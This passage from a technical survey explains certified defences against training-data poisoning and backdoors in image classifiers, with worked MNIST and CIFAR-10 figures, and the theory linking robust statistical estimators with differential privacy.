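The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Among earlier defences, plain bagging ignores how far the attacker moves an image and treats every bag containing a poisoned example as fully compromised. RAB, a 2023 defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without drawing bags, so the noise has to mask all the attacker's changes at once. BagFlip, from 2022, combines bags with random flips of pixel values and labels, but its certificates are based on the number of changed values and cannot use a limit on how far an image moves.

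A random bag of k examples can be drawn from n training examples in n^k ways, so a Neyman–Pearson proof is infeasible once noise is added to the images. Rose and Oprea instead bound f-divergences, chiefly the hockey-stick divergences that make up the privacy profile. They group the bags by s, the number of poisoned examples in each. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence within a group depends only on √s × (largest change per image) ÷ σ. The overall bound is the average across groups, weighted by the probability of each s, so a bag of 100 examples needs only 101 terms.

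In an example on MNIST, each bag contains 100 of the 60,000 images, the noise has σ = 0.5, and an attacker can move each poisoned image by at most 1 in ℓ2 norm. If 462 images are poisoned, 46% of the bags contain none, 36% contain one and 14% contain two. An outcome's probability can differ between clean and poisoned data by up to 68 percentage points in bags with one poisoned image and 84 points in bags with two. The average over all bags is just under 40 points, so a prediction that wins the vote 90% to 10% doesn't change. The analysis of plain bagging treats every affected bag as lost, so it would certify the same prediction against only 305 poisoned images.

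The gain shrinks quickly as the attacker's limit grows. At a change of 2 per image, a bag with one poisoned example loses 95 points, and Rose and Oprea found that on MNIST the certificates were almost the same as with no limit. Noise also makes the models worse. Plain bagging always had the highest certified accuracy when no examples were poisoned. Gaussian noise was usually the best type. Uniform noise could compete only against ℓ1 changes with moderate poisoning, and Laplace noise was slightly ahead only against ℓ1 changes with heavy poisoning.

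### Accuracy against backdoors and changed labels

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small networks for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. They set the chance of any false certificate in the test set at 0.1%. Their clearest results are on the 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7.

In the backdoor test, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1 in ℓ2 norm, but could not change any labels. With 2% of the training set poisoned (260 images), the method still certified more than 45% of the test images. RAB certified almost none once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. RAB has to cover the total ℓ2 change across all 260 images, which is about 16. At a vote share of 90%, this requires noise with σ ≈ 12.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which is too much to train a classifier. The method instead draws bags of 100 images,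 so a typical bag contains only two poisoned images and far less noise is enough.

A program that always answers "1" is right on 52% of these test images, and poisoning can't change its answers. The 45% that the certificates guarantee at 2% poisoning is lower than that, although the real classifier is much more accurate when nobody attacks it. The certificates are more informative at lower poisoning rates.

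When the attacker could also change labels, the method certified some predictions on the same two digits against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the images (about 455). This required bags of only 30 images, heavy noise, and random flips of one label in ten. Random label flips improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. Flipping a label removes the class information the model needs to learn from an example, while adding noise to every pixel leaves most of the image's information intact.

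CIFAR-10 is much harder. In the backdoor experiments, each bag held 1,000 photographs. If the attacker can change photographs freely, a bag of that size limits the certificate to 0.07% of the training set, or 34 images, even when all the models agree. Adding noise can raise this limit when the changes are small, but it also blurs photographs that the networks already struggle to classify. Rose and Oprea leave open how best to balance smaller bags against more noise.

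## Does robustness give privacy in return?

In statistical estimation, there is a general way to build a private method from a robust one, though a robust method is not automatically private. Statistical estimation means working out a property of a population, such as its median age, from a sample of records. An estimator is robust if its answer stays close to the truth after an attacker changes a small share of the records. A private estimator that almost never fails is also robust. Neither result implies that a certified image classifier is private.

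### The first private estimators from robust statistics

The median is the standard example of a robust estimator. An attacker who changes one record can move an average as far as they like, but on typical data they can barely move the median. Dwork and Lei therefore built private estimators from robust ones in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009).

Robustness usually holds only for typical data, while privacy has to hold for every dataset. Suppose 506 of a clinic's 1,011 records give an age of 0 and the other 505 give an age of 100. The median is 0, but changing one record can make it 100. The Laplace mechanism has to allow for this case, so it would add noise of scale 100/ε to every median age the clinic publishes. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out a second difference. A robust estimator has to resist outliers, but a private one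 also has to hide changes to ordinary records.

Dwork and Lei's solution, called Propose-Test-Release, checks whether the data are typical before answering. For the median of n records, it works as follows.

1. The algorithm privately estimates the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the data. It divides the number line into bins whose width is this range divided by the cube root of n.
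2. It counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin, and adds Laplace noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below about (ln n)² + 2, it gives no answer. Otherwise it releases the median with Laplace noise in proportion to the bin width.

If the test fails, the algorithm repeats it with the bins shifted by half a width, in case the median was close to an edge. With a million records from a bell curve, each bin near the median holds about 5,400 records. In at least one of the two attempts, more than 1,300 records would have to change to move the median to another bin, far above the threshold of 193. On the clinic's split data, one change is enough to move it, so the algorithm almost always returns no answer. The guarantee needs a δ above zero because a fragile dataset occasionally passes the test due to the noise.

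### A private estimator that rarely fails is robust

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, studied the opposite direction. Suppose a clinic decides how large an error it can accept, and its ε-private estimator exceeds that error with probability at most β on the original records. As with the poisoned spam filter, group privacy limits the effect of an attack. After k changed records, the probability of an unacceptable error is at most

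e^(kε) · β.

If ε = 1 and β = e^(−20) (about 2 in a billion), changing ten records raises the limit to e^(−10) (about 1 in 22,000). Changing 20 records raises it to 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

A noisy count shows that the bound can be close to the actual probability. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the published count differs from the true count by more than 20 with probability e^(−20). If an attacker changes ten records to raise the true count by 10, the published count differs from the original true count by more than 20 with probability ½e^(−10), which is half the bound.

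The proof tolerates about ln(1/β) ÷ ε changes, so the failure probability β has to be extremely small for the proof to tolerate changes to a fixed share of a large dataset. At ε = 1, tolerating 100 changes in 1,000 records requires β below e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). With a more ordinary β of 1%, the proof tolerates only four changes. However, β only has to account for the estimator's own randomness. The factor e^(kε) does not multiply the separate chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

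The usual way to reduce a randomised algorithm's failure probability β is to run it several times and combine the answers. That doesn't help here, because every run uses the private data again. Under simple composition, ε and ln(1/β) both grow in proportion to the number of runs, so their ratio does not improve. Georgiev and Hopkins note that optimal private estimators often have very small failure probabilities without repetition.

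Approximate differential privacy weakens the result. For an (ε, δ)-private estimator, the limit becomes

e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

With δ = 10^(−6) and the other numbers unchanged, changing ten records raises the limit to 22% instead of 1 in 22,000. At 12 records the limit exceeds 1, and reducing β further would not help, because each changed record may add δ to the failure probability, and later changes can multiply that addition. Robustness to a fixed share of corrupted records therefore requires δ to shrink exponentially as the dataset grows, but privacy researchers usually let it shrink much more slowly.

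Georgiev and Hopkins also used the result to prove limits on private methods. One example is testing whether d measurements are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, for data from a bell curve. Without privacy, this takes on the order of d records. Earlier work had shown that it takes on the order of d² records if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of them. A private test whose failure probability is small enough to make it robust therefore needs about d² records. For 100 measurements, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 records instead of 100.

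### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently present the same general method for converting a robust estimator into a private one. The method scores every candidate answer t by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return t. It uses the exponential mechanism to pick an answer with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score ÷ 2).

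Changing one record changes each score by at most one, so the result is ε-private on every dataset, whether or not the original estimator is robust. Robustness matters for accuracy because it ensures that answers far from the truth have high scores.

For example, suppose the clinic has ten patients of every age from 0 to 100 and one extra patient aged 50, making 1,011 in total. The median is the 506th age in order, which is 50. Only 500 patients are 51 or older, so moving the median to 51 requires changing six records. Each further year requires changing ten more records. The table gives the probability of each answer.

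| Candidate median | Records to change | Probability at ε = 1 | Probability at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 90.9% | 21.0% |
| 49 or 51 (each) | 6 | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| 48 or 52 (each) | 16 | 0.03% | 9.4% |
| 45 or 55 (each) | 46 | practically 0 | 2.1% |
| 40 or 60 (each) | 96 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

At ε = 1, the method's answer is almost always within a year of the true median, whereas the Laplace mechanism would add noise of scale 100. On the split dataset, the method is just as private but useless. Changing one record can move the median to any age from 1 to 100, so at ε = 1 the method returns the true median of 0 only 1.6% of the time.

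### How accurate the private estimator is

A wrong answer is unlikely if its score is high, but there may be a great many wrong answers. Suppose the estimate consists of d numbers, its possible values lie within a distance R of zero, and the robust estimator has error at most α after any K changes. The number of distinguishable answers is then roughly (R/α + 1)^d, and those far from the truth each have a weight of at most e^(−εK/2). Their total probability stays below β if

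K ≥ (2/ε) · (d · ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β)).

Asi and colleagues prove that the private estimator then has error at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β. With R/α = 1,000, ε = 1 and a success probability of 99%, the robust estimator has to tolerate 25 changed records to estimate one number and about 1,390 to estimate 100 numbers. In a dataset of 10,000 records, those are 0.25% and 14% of the records.

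When the answer is a single number, the conversion from robustness to privacy is essentially the best possible. Asi and colleagues show that the smallest error of any ε-private estimator matches, up to constant factors, the smallest error of any robust estimator when about ln(n)/ε records are changed. The result requires a bounded answer and failure probabilities that shrink as a power of n. The proof also uses the conversion from privacy to robustness, since a better private estimator would itself be a better robust estimator. Dwork and Lei's method can also turn robust estimators into private ones, but according to Asi and colleagues its error is larger by a factor of about 1/ε. When the answer consists of d numbers, the equivalence holds only up to a factor of roughly d.

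Many problems with more dimensions still give optimal results. To estimate the mean of d measurements from a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction, Hopkins and colleagues need a number of records on the order of

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · ln(R)/ε,

leaving out a term for the failure probability. The first term is the cost of estimation without privacy. For d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, the terms are 10,000, 1,000 and 691, so privacy adds fairly little.

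The conversion can also be wasteful. When error is defined as the largest mistake in any single measurement, the general analysis still gives a term of d/(αε). Hopkins and colleagues reduced this term to about d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε) by using more detail about which wrong answers an attacker can produce. An optimal robust estimator therefore doesn't always give an optimal private one without further work.

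Pure privacy also requires a known limit R on the range of answers, because the method cannot spread probability over an unlimited range. Approximate privacy removes this requirement but requires a stronger guarantee from the robust estimator. On every dataset, including unusual ones, the estimator must either reject the data or give an answer close to any answer it would give after a limited number of changes to the data.

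The same relationship holds for tests that decide which of two known distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives conversions for these tests and uses privacy to study robust ones. An ε-private test on n records gives a robust test that tolerates on the order of 1/ε changes and needs at most a constant factor more data.

### The cost of computing the scores

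The scores for a median can be computed by counting. For most other estimators, computing a score exactly means searching through all the datasets an attacker could produce, which can take exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues avoided this search in some cases by using robust estimators based on sum-of-squares optimisation, which replaces a hard search with a larger but tractable problem. The results were the first polynomial-time private estimators for bell curves in d dimensions that use close to the minimum number of records. To learn the whole distribution, including its correlations, these estimators need about d² records, while earlier efficient methods that were both robust and private needed about d^3.5. Asi and colleagues left open whether every fast robust estimator can be turned into a fast private one.

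Recent results suggest that fast private estimators sometimes have to be less accurate than slow ones. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies estimates that combine data with prior knowledge. These depend on the average of the actual records, so the conversion needs a robust way to recover the average from before the attack. Ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy adds an error of d/(εn) if computing time is unlimited, and a fast method adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)n^(3/4)). With d = 100 measurements, n = 10,000 records and ε = 1, these errors are 0.01 and 0.03, both smaller than the sampling error of about 0.1. The evidence that no fast method can do better relies on an unproven but widely used assumption about efficient algorithms, and applies when the failure probability is exponentially small in d.

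*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) makes a similar prediction for data in which each person contributes many records. It uses Georgiev and Hopkins' argument to convert a suspected limit on fast robust methods into one on fast private methods. If the suspected limit is correct, fast private methods with very small failure probabilities incur an extra factor equal to the square root of a logarithm.

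*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of robustness closer to what privacy requires. Ordinary robustness compares the estimate after an attack with the truth, while the new measure compares it with the estimate before the attack. For the median of 10,000 records from a standard bell curve, ordinary robustness guarantees only that changing one record moves the median by at most about 0.01, although the actual effect is about 0.0001.

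They also proved that highly accurate estimators cannot be arbitrarily stable. Suppose an attacker changes a share η of n records drawn from a bell curve in d dimensions. Any estimator that achieves the best possible accuracy for the mean can then move by at least about η + √(ηd/n). The second term arises even if the attacker only replaces records with fresh ones from the same population, because an accurate estimate must change when the data change.

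### Why a certified image classifier is different

A robustness certificate for an image classifier applies to one test image, so it doesn't make the classifier private with respect to its training data. Certificates don't make the classifier private with respect to test images either, because some images have no certificate.

The problem is clearest near a decision boundary. Suppose "dog" wins 51% of the noisy votes on one image and 49% on a neighbouring one, with "cat" getting the rest. A single noisy run reveals almost nothing about which image the classifier received. But taking the majority over 100,000 runs averages out the randomness that made a single run private. The answer is then practically always "dog" on the first image and "cat" on the second, so anyone who sees it can tell the images apart.

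In principle, the conversion for estimators could produce a new, private classifier. It would score each label by the distance from the image to the nearest image with that label, then pick a label at random, favouring those with smaller distances. Suppose neighbouring images are at most r apart, ε is 1 and there are only two labels. If the nearest image labelled "cat" is 10r from a picture of a dog, the new classifier answers "cat" 0.7% of the time. If it is only r away, the classifier does so 38% of the time. But finding these distances is usually infeasible for a large network.

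The conversion works better for classifiers certified against poisoning, because the attacker changes records in a dataset, as in estimation. In Deep Partition Aggregation, adding or removing a training example changes at most one vote, so the exponential mechanism can use the vote counts as scores. If 90 models vote "dog" and 10 vote "cat", the mechanism returns "dog" 99.97% of the time at ε = 0.2. That ε covers only one answer, so under simple composition 1,000 answers have a total ε of 200.
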